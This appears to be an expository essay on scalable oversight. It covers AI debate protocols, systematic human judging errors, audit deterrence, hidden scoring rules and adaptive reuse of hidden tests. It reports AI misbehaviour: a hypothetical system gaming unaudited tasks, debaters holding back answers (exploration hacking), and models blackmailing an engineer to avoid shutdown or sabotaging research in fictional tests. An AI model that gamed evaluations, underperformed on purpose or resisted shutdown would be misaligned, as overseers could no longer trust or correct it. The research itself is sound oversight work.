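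Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest physics arguments as trees and reached around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. To side with the honest debater on a final claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they consider probably unreasonable. A judge could refuse every argument of this kind and never fall for a false one (soundness, in the language of interactive proofs), but would then reject many true conclusions (a loss of completeness).

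Alice's trick exploits a limit on what Bob can compute. The judge would already answer each of the 1,024 questions correctly, so a better judge would not help.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring Alice to write out her complete argument in steps that a person could check. Bob then points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, asking a person at most one question. If the argument has a bad step, Bob can find it by predicting how a person would judge each step.

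*Doubly-efficient debate* is so named because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of questions people must answer does not grow with the length of the argument.

A more realistic version allows for disagreement between people. Suppose a researcher asks Alice to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, excluding studies with clear flaws. Alice leaves out one study and says that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob disputes this, several people look at the study. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins. Under this protocol, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 60% and a false one with probability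 at most 40%. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap.

The number of human answers now grows with K², where K measures how much a small change in people's answers can change the final result. The saving is greatest if K stays constant as the work gets longer, and it disappears if K grows at least as fast as the square root of the work's length.

All this assumes that Alice can write the whole argument out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 discussion of the protocol, explains that an AI system may have learned shortcuts that people could follow only in a vast number of steps. If a piece of work relies on 1,000 shortcuts, each of which would take 1,000 steps to spell out, the complete argument has a million steps. Alice could instead list the 1,000 shortcuts and spell out only the one that Bob disputes, for a total of 2,000 steps. But then Bob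 may know that one of her results is wrong without knowing which, and obfuscated arguments are possible again.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, found a way to keep the shortened argument. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each part is to be true. One round works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
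2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim.

In each round, Alice earns reward if Bob's new probabilities contradict his earlier one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice earns reward according to how far off Bob was. If she gets the direction wrong, she loses reward.

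Suppose Alice gives 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 99% chance of being true. Because Alice can't find the false subclaim either, the one she picks is almost certainly true. Bob's estimate is then off by only one percentage point, and Alice earns almost nothing from the flaw.

But a dishonest Bob can use the same reply against a true claim. If all 100 subclaims are true and the main claim depends on every one of them, he can still say that exactly one is false and be off by only one percentage point on each. To keep an honest Alice from losing such debates, the proof requires her to find a *stable* argument, in which small changes in the subclaims' probabilities only slightly change the main claim's probability. Only completeness depends on stability. If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob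 can still defeat it when it is false, but he may also defeat it when it is true.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the current version of the theory, corrects an error in the original main theorem caused by its definition of stability. The corrected theorem shows that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward and uses computation comparable to hers. But the bound on his computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor exceeds a billion for ten subclaims, so q has to stay small. Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim in her own honest argument.

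In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but cautioned that it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes explained that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020, where the difficulty was telling long honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones. A judge could always have been safe by ignoring both. Irving agreed with the caution. The protocol removes the reward for obfuscation, but it doesn't recover the true conclusions for which Alice has only a fragile argument.

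### Objecting to fragile arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a simpler protocol that covers the same class of problems and has stronger guarantees. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "the claim is true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it". They also agree on a number of levels d and a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be. The debate then runs as follows:

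1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into q subclaims and says which are true. If her answers do not yield her claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her claim is to errors in the subclaims. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues with it from step 2.
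5. After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers, or two thirds, support her claim. A majority is 50, so if her claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, and she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he lands on a lie with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. For any large number of papers, she must be lying about at least a sixth of the total. Those lies are among the two thirds she cites, so Bob's chance of picking one is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

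Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her claim. A single lie can change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it. Under the new protocol, he can instead object that her claim is too sensitive to single errors, and she loses. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction. When every piece of evidence depends on fallible judgement, people should be suspicious of a conclusion that one mistake would overturn.

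The measure of sensitivity is called *fractional block sensitivity*. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of subclaims whose errors would overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the subclaims that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, each can have a weight of 1/17, because overturning the claim takes at least 17 errors among them. The sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1, because a single error overturns the claim, and the sensitivity is 50. A proof in which all 1,000 steps must be right has a sensitivity of 1,000.

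Bob then picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's claim is false, her lies overturn it, so together they weigh at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. Bob therefore lands on a lie with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice now has to defend a false subclaim, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels, a person catches her with probability at least

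1/ρᵈ

If the limit is 4 and there are three levels, the chance that one debate catches a false claim is 1/4³, or 1 in 64. An honest Alice never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her claim if she loses once. With about 300 repetitions, a false claim gets through less than 1% of the time. With 99 subclaims per claim and three levels, the full tree ends in 99³ = 970,299 questions. Doubly-efficient debate would need a person to answer only one of them, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree.

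### Honesty whatever the opponent does

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning it works whatever the other does. If Alice's claim is true and she can find a suitable argument, she wins every debate by defending it honestly, so learning how Bob plays cannot improve her result. If her claim is false, her chance of losing a debate is at least 1 in 64, even if she knows Bob's entire program and spreads her lies where he is least likely to look. As in Freivalds' test for matrix products, she can know everything about the check except the outcomes of its random choices.

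Bob could sometimes catch his opponent sooner if he could guess where she tends to lie. But after enough repetitions of the debate, he wins almost every time anyway, so he would gain almost nothing from a model of her.

Prover-estimator debate offers only a *Stackelberg* guarantee. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy, and the other sees it and chooses the best reply. For every fixed strategy a dishonest Alice might use, Bob has a reply that defeats it, but he may need a different reply for each strategy. Similarly, every move in rock, paper, scissors loses to another, but no move beats all the others. During training, a Bob who defeats the current Alice may lose to a later version of her. An Alice who models the current Bob could exploit his weaknesses until he adapts. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for every update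 to Alice, whereas in Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob's strategy never has to change.

The two guarantees also differ in which questions they cover. The theorem for prover-estimator debate covers only the average over a collection of questions. At equilibrium, Alice answers a fraction greater than 1 − 5ε of them correctly, where ε is a small number that depends on the training. If ε is 1%, up to 5% of her answers may be wrong. That leaves room for a system like Cotra's Alex, which is generally honest but recognizes 20 tasks in every 1,000 where gaming would benefit it. The sensitivity-based protocol gives its guarantee for each question separately, so Alice gains nothing by recognizing special cases.

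### A limit on every protocol of this kind

Li and colleagues also prove that no checker with the same tools can do much better. Suppose that the sensitivity of the argument is at least ρ at every level, and that all the final questions are different. Then any checker that can only query the oracle needs at least on the order of ρᵈ queries, even if it sees the whole tree and has help from an honest Bob. This count includes both Bob's predictions of what people would say and the questions put to real people.

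The proof shows that for any checker with m queries, there is a set of final answers that would overturn the conclusion if they were different, but the checker has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of looking at any of them. When it looks at none of them, it cannot tell a true conclusion from a false one. To be right 99% of the time whether the conclusion is true or false, it needs at least 0.98 × ρᵈ queries. With three levels, that is 63 queries at a sensitivity of 4 and 122,500 at a sensitivity of 50, as in the example of the 50 papers.

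The bound applies when human judgement is treated as a black box. Interactive proofs get around such limits by using the formula behind the answers. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, since that would take something like reading its code. They leave open whether some other relaxation might help. Until someone finds one, fragile arguments will still take a lot of work to check under any debate rules.

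### Which questions have stable arguments

The usefulness of these protocols therefore depends on how many important questions have a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved in their original analysis that stable arguments exist when each claim that people judge has enough independent evidence, because a majority vote can then give the right answer despite some errors. Much of empirical science meets this condition, but an argument in which every step has to be right does not.

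Most real work seems to contain at least one step of that kind. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of spelling out what a question means before collecting evidence on it. If Alice gets that wrong, all the evidence may be about the wrong question. The theorems for prover-estimator debate assume that everyone knows such steps, which is unrealistic for a debate in ordinary language.

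Alice could partly fix this by proving the mathematical parts in Lean and debating only the rest. A chain of 1,000 deductions would then count as one subclaim with a near-certain answer, so it would no longer make the argument fragile. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues suggest this in case all relevant problems turn out to be either precise, like mathematics, or supported by many pieces of evidence.

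The rule for combining subclaims also has to be right. In the example, the agreed rule is that the majority of papers settles the matter. If most of the papers are sound but the minority used a far better method, Alice can win the debate honestly and still leave the judge with a false belief. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify whether a proposed split into subclaims is valid, and they let the rule reject any split that is hard to verify.

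Some knowledge may have no stable argument to support it. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts can often be 90% sure of an answer but unable to write an argument that would justify this confidence to a layperson. Their confidence may come from having seen many similar cases. Barnes still hopes that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because whatever debaters know usually has a compact and stable argument. She also hopes that a better protocol might make it possible to recognize when a debate follows the debaters' own understanding closely enough that they would notice a flaw. Neither the old experiments nor the new theorems show how often either is true.

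### Whether the debaters play well

Training may fail to find a good strategy even when one has been proven to exist. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 of a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. A debater that starts lying again would then win. UK AISI adds the risk of *exploration hacking*, in which a debater holds back its best answers so that training never reinforces them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists, but their proof uses a procedure that takes exponential time, so training would have to find one by other means.

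The debaters' relative ability matters too. One reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes they have access to the same knowledge, as two copies of one model would. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she might make arguments that Bob could not defend against. The theory was supposed to make the capability gap between the debaters and the judge harmless, but there would then be a similar gap between the debaters.

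Li and colleagues' protocol is much less exposed to this problem. Bob only has to calculate weights and pick at random, without knowing whether any of Alice's subclaims is true. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, an ordinary computer program could do both, and it would not collude with Alice or lose the ability to catch her. Alice may still fail to find a stable argument for something she knows, or refuse to give it, but the judge would then reject a true claim rather than accept a false one.

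These theorems apply only to debates with such rules. In the Debate game that Engels and colleagues used to measure oversight, two models defended opposite answers without these rules, so the results do not test the theorems.

### When people are wrong in predictable ways

In all these protocols, the right answer to a final question is whatever the human judgement oracle returns. Soundness therefore means the verdict agrees with what people would conclude if they answered every question in the tree. If their answers are wrong, the verdict can be wrong even though the theorem holds.

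Random mistakes are manageable. Suppose people misjudge 5% of the final questions in the three-level example. An honest Alice would then lose about 5% of her debates, and a liar might lose as few as 6.4%, so a single defeat would not prove that a debater lied. But if nine people judge each question and err independently, the majority is wrong only about once in 30,000 questions, and 300 repetitions can again distinguish a liar from an honest debater.

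Asking more people does not help if they all make the same mistake. Suppose judges believe any paper with a confident summary. If at least 17 unsound papers have one, Alice can add them to the 49 that really support her claim, and each will pass, however often Bob picks it. A stable argument still offers some protection, because Alice needs 17 such errors rather than one. If judges are fooled by only five of the 17 papers, Bob has a 12 in 66 chance of exposing her with each pick. The pessimistic argument still applies to systematic errors, since premise 2 requires only that the optimizer can predict some of the evaluator's mistakes.

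*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to tolerate some of these errors. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks up to the same fraction of questions, and he may replace the human answer to any question it marks. An honest Bob can correct people's mistakes, but a dishonest one can spoil correct answers, so Alice wins only if her argument would survive errors in the worst possible places.

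Nobody can write such a rule for every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking the copy, for each question, whether it would overrule the human answer. The judge could test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't overrule the human too often. But the copy would have to plan in advance for every turn the debate might take, and Irving does not yet know how to avoid this. The result also may not hold for debaters with limited computing power.

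Another difficulty is deciding which questions the fraction covers. If it covers a million questions that people ordinarily face, and ε is 1%, people may be wrong about 10,000 of them. Three hundred debates end in at most 300 different questions, and a skilled Alice might steer every debate to one of those 10,000, even though the average error rate is low. The fraction could instead cover the questions that trained debaters produce, which developers can observe. But developers would then have to assume that people are right about 99% of the questions a debater has chosen for their effect on the judge, which is much harder to believe.

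The computer engineer Wei Dai raised two objections in the discussion of Irving's proposal. One is that developers cannot measure ε on questions whose true answer nobody knows. Irving replied that larger teams with more time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little, though he admitted that this "isn't amazing". The safety margin would then depend on how high ε can go before useful progress stops rather than on how often people are wrong.

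Wei Dai's other objection is that Bob may have too much power. The answers that are relevant to any one question are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could mark and overrule all of them. In the example, he could replace 10,000 answers, and an honest Alice whose case rests on 99 papers could not win. If the fraction were measured against the questions that come up in debates, he could overrule only a few of her papers, but this requires the less believable assumption about people's accuracy.

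Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, doubted that a single number can describe human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or ill, and these may be close to random, but mistakes caused by flattery or other manipulation all favor the outcome the manipulator wants. UK AISI likewise warns that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time.

The problem also affects prover-estimator debate. Charlie Steiner imagined judges who find any claim with a negative tone improbable. Alice, the prover, writes the subclaims, so she can choose their tone. Bob, the estimator, can either predict the judges' biased answers, which makes his probabilities contradict one another, or keep his probabilities consistent and disagree with the judges. Alice earns reward either way. Irving answered that such a bias may mislead people regardless of the debate protocol, because they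 would reach the wrong conclusion even if they worked through every question themselves.

Irving notes that the institute's own outline of a debate-based safety case already lists systematic human error as a weak point. This is a particular worry because many organizations plan to use debate and similar methods to oversee AI systems that do safety research, and people "love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". A debater could exploit that bias while knowing almost nothing else about its judges.

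## What an optimizer cannot know or compute about its evaluator

A debater can exploit a bias such as the judges' optimism only if it knows about the bias and finds an argument that uses it. Premises 2 and 3 of the pessimistic argument assume that an optimizer can do both. But it may fail because it lacks the computation for the search, cannot tell which outputs somebody will audit, has seen too few scores, or has the wrong idea of its evaluator. Any of these limits can apply even if the evaluator makes errors.

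### Errors that exist but nobody can find

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, often 256 bits. Suppose a developer reviews a program written by an AI, records its fingerprint, and sets the company's servers to run only files with that fingerprint. There are far more possible files than fingerprints, so a vast number of other files, some of them malicious, almost certainly share the approved one, and the servers would run any of them.

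An optimizer can read every line of a hash function's code and still be unable to find two programs with the same fingerprint. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a page by the US standards agency, lists collision resistance among the properties that an approved hash function should have. This means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. The developer needs this property because the AI also wrote the approved program, so it might be able to use any matching pair. With 256-bit fingerprints, finding a match by trial takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A computer making a billion billion attempts per second would need about 11 trillion years.

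Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that because a matching pair (a collision) exists, a short, fast program that prints it also exists, but nobody knows which pair to put in the program. The function's security therefore depends on "humanity's inability to find a collision". For the fingerprint check, premise 1 is true and premise 3 is false.

This kind of security depends on who is searching. Almost no widely used hash function has a proof that collisions are hard to find. People trust these functions because many attempts to break them have failed. SHA-1, one of Rogaway's examples, lost that trust in 2017, when researchers from Google and the CWI Institute in Amsterdam demonstrated an attack. In 2022 NIST announced a plan to phase it out.

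AI systems are now finding cryptographic weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. But the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". If an evaluator relied on that mathematics, an optimizer could now find some errors that were previously out of reach, even though the evaluator had not changed. Freivalds' test does not have this problem, because its error bound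 holds against any amount of computing power.

A learned judge lacks even a well-tested conjecture of this kind. Cryptographers defend a protocol by giving an explicit procedure that would turn any successful attack on it into a collision. The equivalent for a learned judge would be a procedure that turned any bad essay it approved into a solution to a problem that experts have long failed to solve. No such procedure is known, and it is hard to see how to construct one for a judge that is a set of weights fitted to examples.

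The judge's scores also make the search easier. A judge has to give somewhat better drafts higher scores, or a model could not learn from it in training, and the same gradual scores can lead the model towards the judge's errors. Someone searching for a file with a matching fingerprint gets no such help, because a file whose fingerprint almost matches is no closer to a match than any other file. In experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, small language models with no information about their judges found such errors within about 1,000 training steps. Some errors can be found with hardly any searching. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that models trained on a judge's feedback may learn its biases, such as a preference for long answers.

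### Audits the optimizer cannot foresee

Developers can also check some outputs more thoroughly without revealing which ones. Let g be what the optimizer gains over honest work if its gaming goes unnoticed, and L what it loses if somebody catches it. Let p be the probability of an audit, and d the probability that an audit detects the gaming. Gaming then earns (1 − pd)g − pdL on average, so the audits deter it when

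p·d·L > (1 − p·d)·g

which is the same as pd > g/(g + L). If g is 1 and L is 9, pd has to exceed 0.1. The table shows how often developers must audit to achieve this, and how the answer changes with a much larger penalty:

| Chance that an audit detects gaming | Audit rate needed if L = 9 | Audit rate needed if L = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | above 10% | above 1% |
| 50% | above 20% | above 2% |
| 5% | impossible | above 20% |
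| 0% | impossible | impossible |

Keeping secret which tasks will be checked can matter a lot when detection is good. Suppose auditors check 30% of 1,000 tasks and detect gaming in half the gamed tasks they check. Gaming a task gains the optimizer 1 if undetected and loses it 9 if detected. An optimizer that cannot tell which tasks will be checked loses an average of 0.5 per task by gaming. If it can tell, it works honestly on those 300 tasks, games the other 700 and gains 700.

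As with the 20 tasks that Alex could recognize, a good average audit rate is not enough. If the auditors check half of 500 coding tasks and a tenth of 500 writing tasks, the average rate is still 30%. But on the writing tasks pd is only 0.05, so gaming each one earns 0.5.

The condition also has to hold for every kind of gaming the optimizer can produce. Auditors may catch half of all gamed outputs but only 5% of those that use one particular trick. With a penalty of 9, that trick would still be worth using even if they audited everything. In the SmartVault, auditors who watched every video would still see a diamond on its pedestal. Keeping the timing of audits secret is useless if the auditors cannot recognize gaming when they see it. Private coins work well in interactive proofs because each test has a known chance of exposing any false claim.

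The last column of the table suggests that a harsher penalty could make up for poor detection. That is true only if the auditors rarely condemn honest work. Let f be the chance that they mistake an honest output for a gamed one, with the same penalty. The condition becomes

p·(d − f)·L > (1 − p·d)·g

If auditors flag 5% of gamed outputs and 5% of honest ones, no penalty can deter gaming. If they audit everything and flag only 4% of honest outputs, the penalty has to exceed 95 times the gain from gaming. False accusations would then cost honest work an average of more than 3.8 times that gain per task.

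### Keeping the scoring rule vague

Developers could hide how they will score outputs, rather than which outputs they will audit. Jeremy Bentham recommended something similar for civil service examinations in 1830, arguing that candidates who did not know which part of the field would come up would have to learn all of it. More recently, critics of hospital ratings in England have also compared hidden scoring to unseen exams. US law schools, which were ranked by a published formula, raised their scores by cutting full-time enrollment and creating make-work jobs for their graduates.

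*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses when an employer benefits from being vague about how pay is set. The employer wants balanced effort on two tasks, but the worker finds one of them easier and only the worker knows which. If pay is a published weighted sum of the results, the worker concentrates too much on the easier task. Even a menu of such contracts cannot get workers to put effort into both tasks regardless of which one they find easier. The employer can instead announce two formulas, each favouring a different task, and promise to choose between them at random once the work is done. A worker who dislikes risk will then work on both tasks.

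For example, a worker has ten hours to split between two tasks, and an hour produces 1.1 points on the easier task or 1 point on the harder one. One formula weights the easier task at 90% and the harder one at 10%, and a second formula reverses the weights.

| How the worker spends the ten hours | Pay under one formula | Pay under the other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the easier task | 9.9 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
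| Five on each | 5.45 | 5.05 | 5.25 |

A cautious worker gives up 0.25 on average to avoid the risk of earning only 1.1, while a worker who cares only about the average ignores the risk and neglects the harder task.

The employer pays for this caution through higher wages. Ederer and colleagues show that for any vague scheme, some transparent contract produces the same total effort with less risk to the worker, who would therefore accept lower wages. Vagueness is worth the extra wages only when the employer cares enough about balanced effort. Some transparent contract is always better if the worker has no private information, or isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks. Vagueness works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker is very risk-averse and the employer measures results precisely.

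The need for risk aversion is a problem for AI training, because reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average reward. Flipping a coin between weights of 90/10 and 10/90 therefore has the same effect as publishing a 50/50 rule. Cotra's concession that uncertainty would probably make Alex less likely to attempt fraud depends on the penalty for getting caught, which deters even an optimizer that is indifferent to risk. Developers could get a similar effect from vague weights by approving only outputs that score at least 5 under whichever formula the coin selects. One-sided work would then pass half the time and balanced work every time, so balanced work would earn a higher average reward. But with or without this threshold, the optimizer gets no reward for a quality that both formulas leave out.

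### How fast a hidden test wears out

An optimizer that starts with no knowledge of its evaluator can learn from the scores it receives. Suppose a student who knows nothing about a subject can resubmit a true-or-false exam with 100 questions, changing one answer at a time and keeping the changes that raise the score. After about 100 submissions, the student would have a perfect score but would still get only about half the answers right on a new exam. Developers who keep whichever change improves a benchmark score do something similar, usually without meaning to. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls the resulting gap between the winning score and performance on new data a "winner's curse".

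The theory of *adaptive data analysis* measures how quickly this happens. A scorer holds n examples drawn at random from a population. An analyst asks questions of the form "What share of the population does this model get right?", and the scorer must answer each within a fixed margin of error. The questions are adaptive if they may depend on earlier answers.

If the analyst writes down all the questions in advance, the scorer can answer each one with a plain average over n examples, and the number of questions it can answer accurately grows exponentially with n. If the analyst instead chooses questions after seeing earlier answers, plain averages can fail after a number of questions proportional to n. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that adding a little random noise to each answer raises this limit to about n².

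The limit grows with the square of n because the noise must hide each example while leaving the answers useful. A single example can move an average over n examples by at most 1/n, so a little noise hides its influence. But an analyst who asks k related questions can average the answers and reduce the noise by a factor of √k. The noise must therefore be at least about √k/n to keep each example hidden, and it must also stay within the margin of error. Both are possible only while k is at most on the order of n².

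The margin of error matters a great deal in practice. According to *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024), answering k adaptive questions to within α takes about √k/α² examples, compared with log k/α² for questions fixed in advance. For a hidden test with 10,000 examples and a margin of 5 percentage points, and ignoring constant factors, this gives:

| Method | Growth with n | Questions supported |
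|---|---|---|
| Adaptive questions, new examples for each | n | 25 |
| Adaptive questions, same examples, noisy answers | n² | 625 |
| Questions fixed in advance, plain averages | exponential | about 72 billion |

A test with ten times as many examples could answer 62,500 adaptive questions, a hundred times as many.

No practical method can do much better in general. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed that no efficient scorer can handle more than about n³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about n², which matches what noise achieves. The n² limit for efficient scorers assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The proof uses such functions to hide part of each question from the scorer, so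 here computational hardness works against the evaluator. If each example has on the order of n² attributes, the same limit applies even to a scorer with unlimited computing power.

A scorer can answer more than n² questions in two cases. If the number of possible examples is not too large compared with n, a scorer with enormous computing power can answer exponentially many. Dwork and colleagues also found an efficient method for questions that arrive in a few batches, where only the choice of a new batch depends on earlier answers. It needs about r·log k/α² examples to answer k questions in r batches with a margin of error α. A million questions in ten batches would take about 55,000 examples at a 5-point margin, instead of 400,000 if every question could depend on earlier answers.

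The scorer also needs randomness against a strong enough opponent. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any scorer without random noise fail after roughly n questions. An analyst with realistic computing power cannot do this, because the scorer can generate numbers that look random to that analyst.

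A developer can apply the theory through a *reusable holdout*, described in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Analysts can use the training data freely, but they can consult the hidden examples only through a program that limits what each answer reveals. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that this method still handles only about n² "bad" hypotheses.

### Why real leaderboards have lasted longer

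These limits all describe the worst case, and results in practice have often been better. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a prediction-contest site, that found little severe overfitting. Before that analysis, Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing a test leads to overfitting. When researchers rebuilt well-known image benchmarks with new pictures, absolute scores shifted but the relative progress of models mostly held up.

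One explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear new records. A leaderboard that reports only these records reveals very little, and the number of examples it needs for k submissions grows only with log k, as it would if the submissions did not depend on earlier results.

Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria and users can choose how to weight them. Suppose three models' error rates on two tasks are 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. The second model sets a record if the tasks count equally, and the third sets one if only the second task counts. With more criteria, more submissions can set a record under some weighting, and each record reveals a little about the hidden examples. The required test size still grows with log k if the number of criteria is fixed, but once that number reaches the order of log k, the size grows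 with √k, as it does for unrestricted adaptive questions.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved versions of four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the attacker came first on the reused half of the data but not on the held-out half in 49% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard showed the task-by-task results of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development. Still, the result suggests caution with detailed rubrics, because feedback on each criterion helps an honest developer more than a single total does but also makes the test unreliable sooner.

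The theory covers only sampling error, which occurs when the hidden examples happen to differ from the population they came from. If an AI judge overrates long answers everywhere, they will score too high even on a perfectly protected test, and again on new examples. Limiting feedback therefore does little about an evaluator's systematic errors. It also does little to protect the evaluator used in training, because the model has to receive that evaluator's scores to learn from them. It is mainly useful for keeping evaluators that are not used in training informative.

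### When the optimizer is wrong about its evaluator

An optimizer acts on what it believes about audits, which may be wrong. Take g = 1 and L = 9 again, so that gaming earns more than honesty when pd is below 0.1. If the true value is 0.05 but the system believes it is 0.2, it will be honest although gaming would earn more. If the true value is 0.2 but the system believes it is 0.05, it will game its tasks and lose an average of 1 on each.

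Penalties in training can correct the overconfident system, but the overcautious one never tries gaming, so it never gets rewarded for it. It can stay honest for a long time, though a few accidental successes at gaming could be enough for training to make it dishonest. After deployment, when training has stopped, penalties may no longer correct the overconfident system either.

False beliefs can also lead models to misbehave in ways that no evaluator would reward. In OpenAI's tests, for example, models concluded that they were meant to follow dangerous instructions. A related case comes from Anthropic's research on *agentic misalignment*, in which models act badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved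 as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. This explanation is supported by the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, although it still did so fairly often under its own name.

If that is right, the model was not trying to please a grader. Ignorance of the evaluator removes one cause of bad behaviour but not others, so developers cannot assume that a confused model is safe.

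### What a held-out evaluator can detect

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on cases like those in the tests. They generated scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted. The rate of misaligned behaviour, averaged over three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime), fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

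Training on cases like the test made the problem look almost solved on these tests, but it did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits with different scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. In the inspection condition, it lowers d, because a test that used to reveal a broad problem now reveals almost nothing, although most of the problem is still there. The model did not need to know anything about its evaluators for this to happen. It may have learned good behaviour only in one type of story.

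A better training set consisted of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asked the AI for advice, so the AI never faced the dilemma itself. Training on these conversations produced the same improvement on the three tests with about 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 85 million, and it also improved the results of the broader audit. Without that audit, the two approaches would have looked equally successful.

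Kutasov and colleagues kept the test scenarios out of the advice data, but they used the test scores to compare many versions of their training sets. This is a mild form of adaptive reuse, which makes a hidden test less reliable over time. A few dozen comparisons reveal far less about the test than thousands of training steps would, and the broader audit gives some independent support. Still, an evaluator is no longer fully held out once its results help developers decide which model or method to keep. Developers who want to rely on an audit need at least one set of results that they have not used this way.

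Such an audit also becomes less secret over time. Anthropic had trained the base models in these experiments before it published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have read about it, but later models may have. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) lists contamination of training data with test material as a general weakness of benchmarks. Published papers also explain how researchers build their audits, and a model that has read enough of them might recognize a new scenario from its style. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends private tests, regular new examples and a public record of when a model's training data ends. These measures slow the loss of secrecy, but new examples built by a published method may still resemble the old ones.

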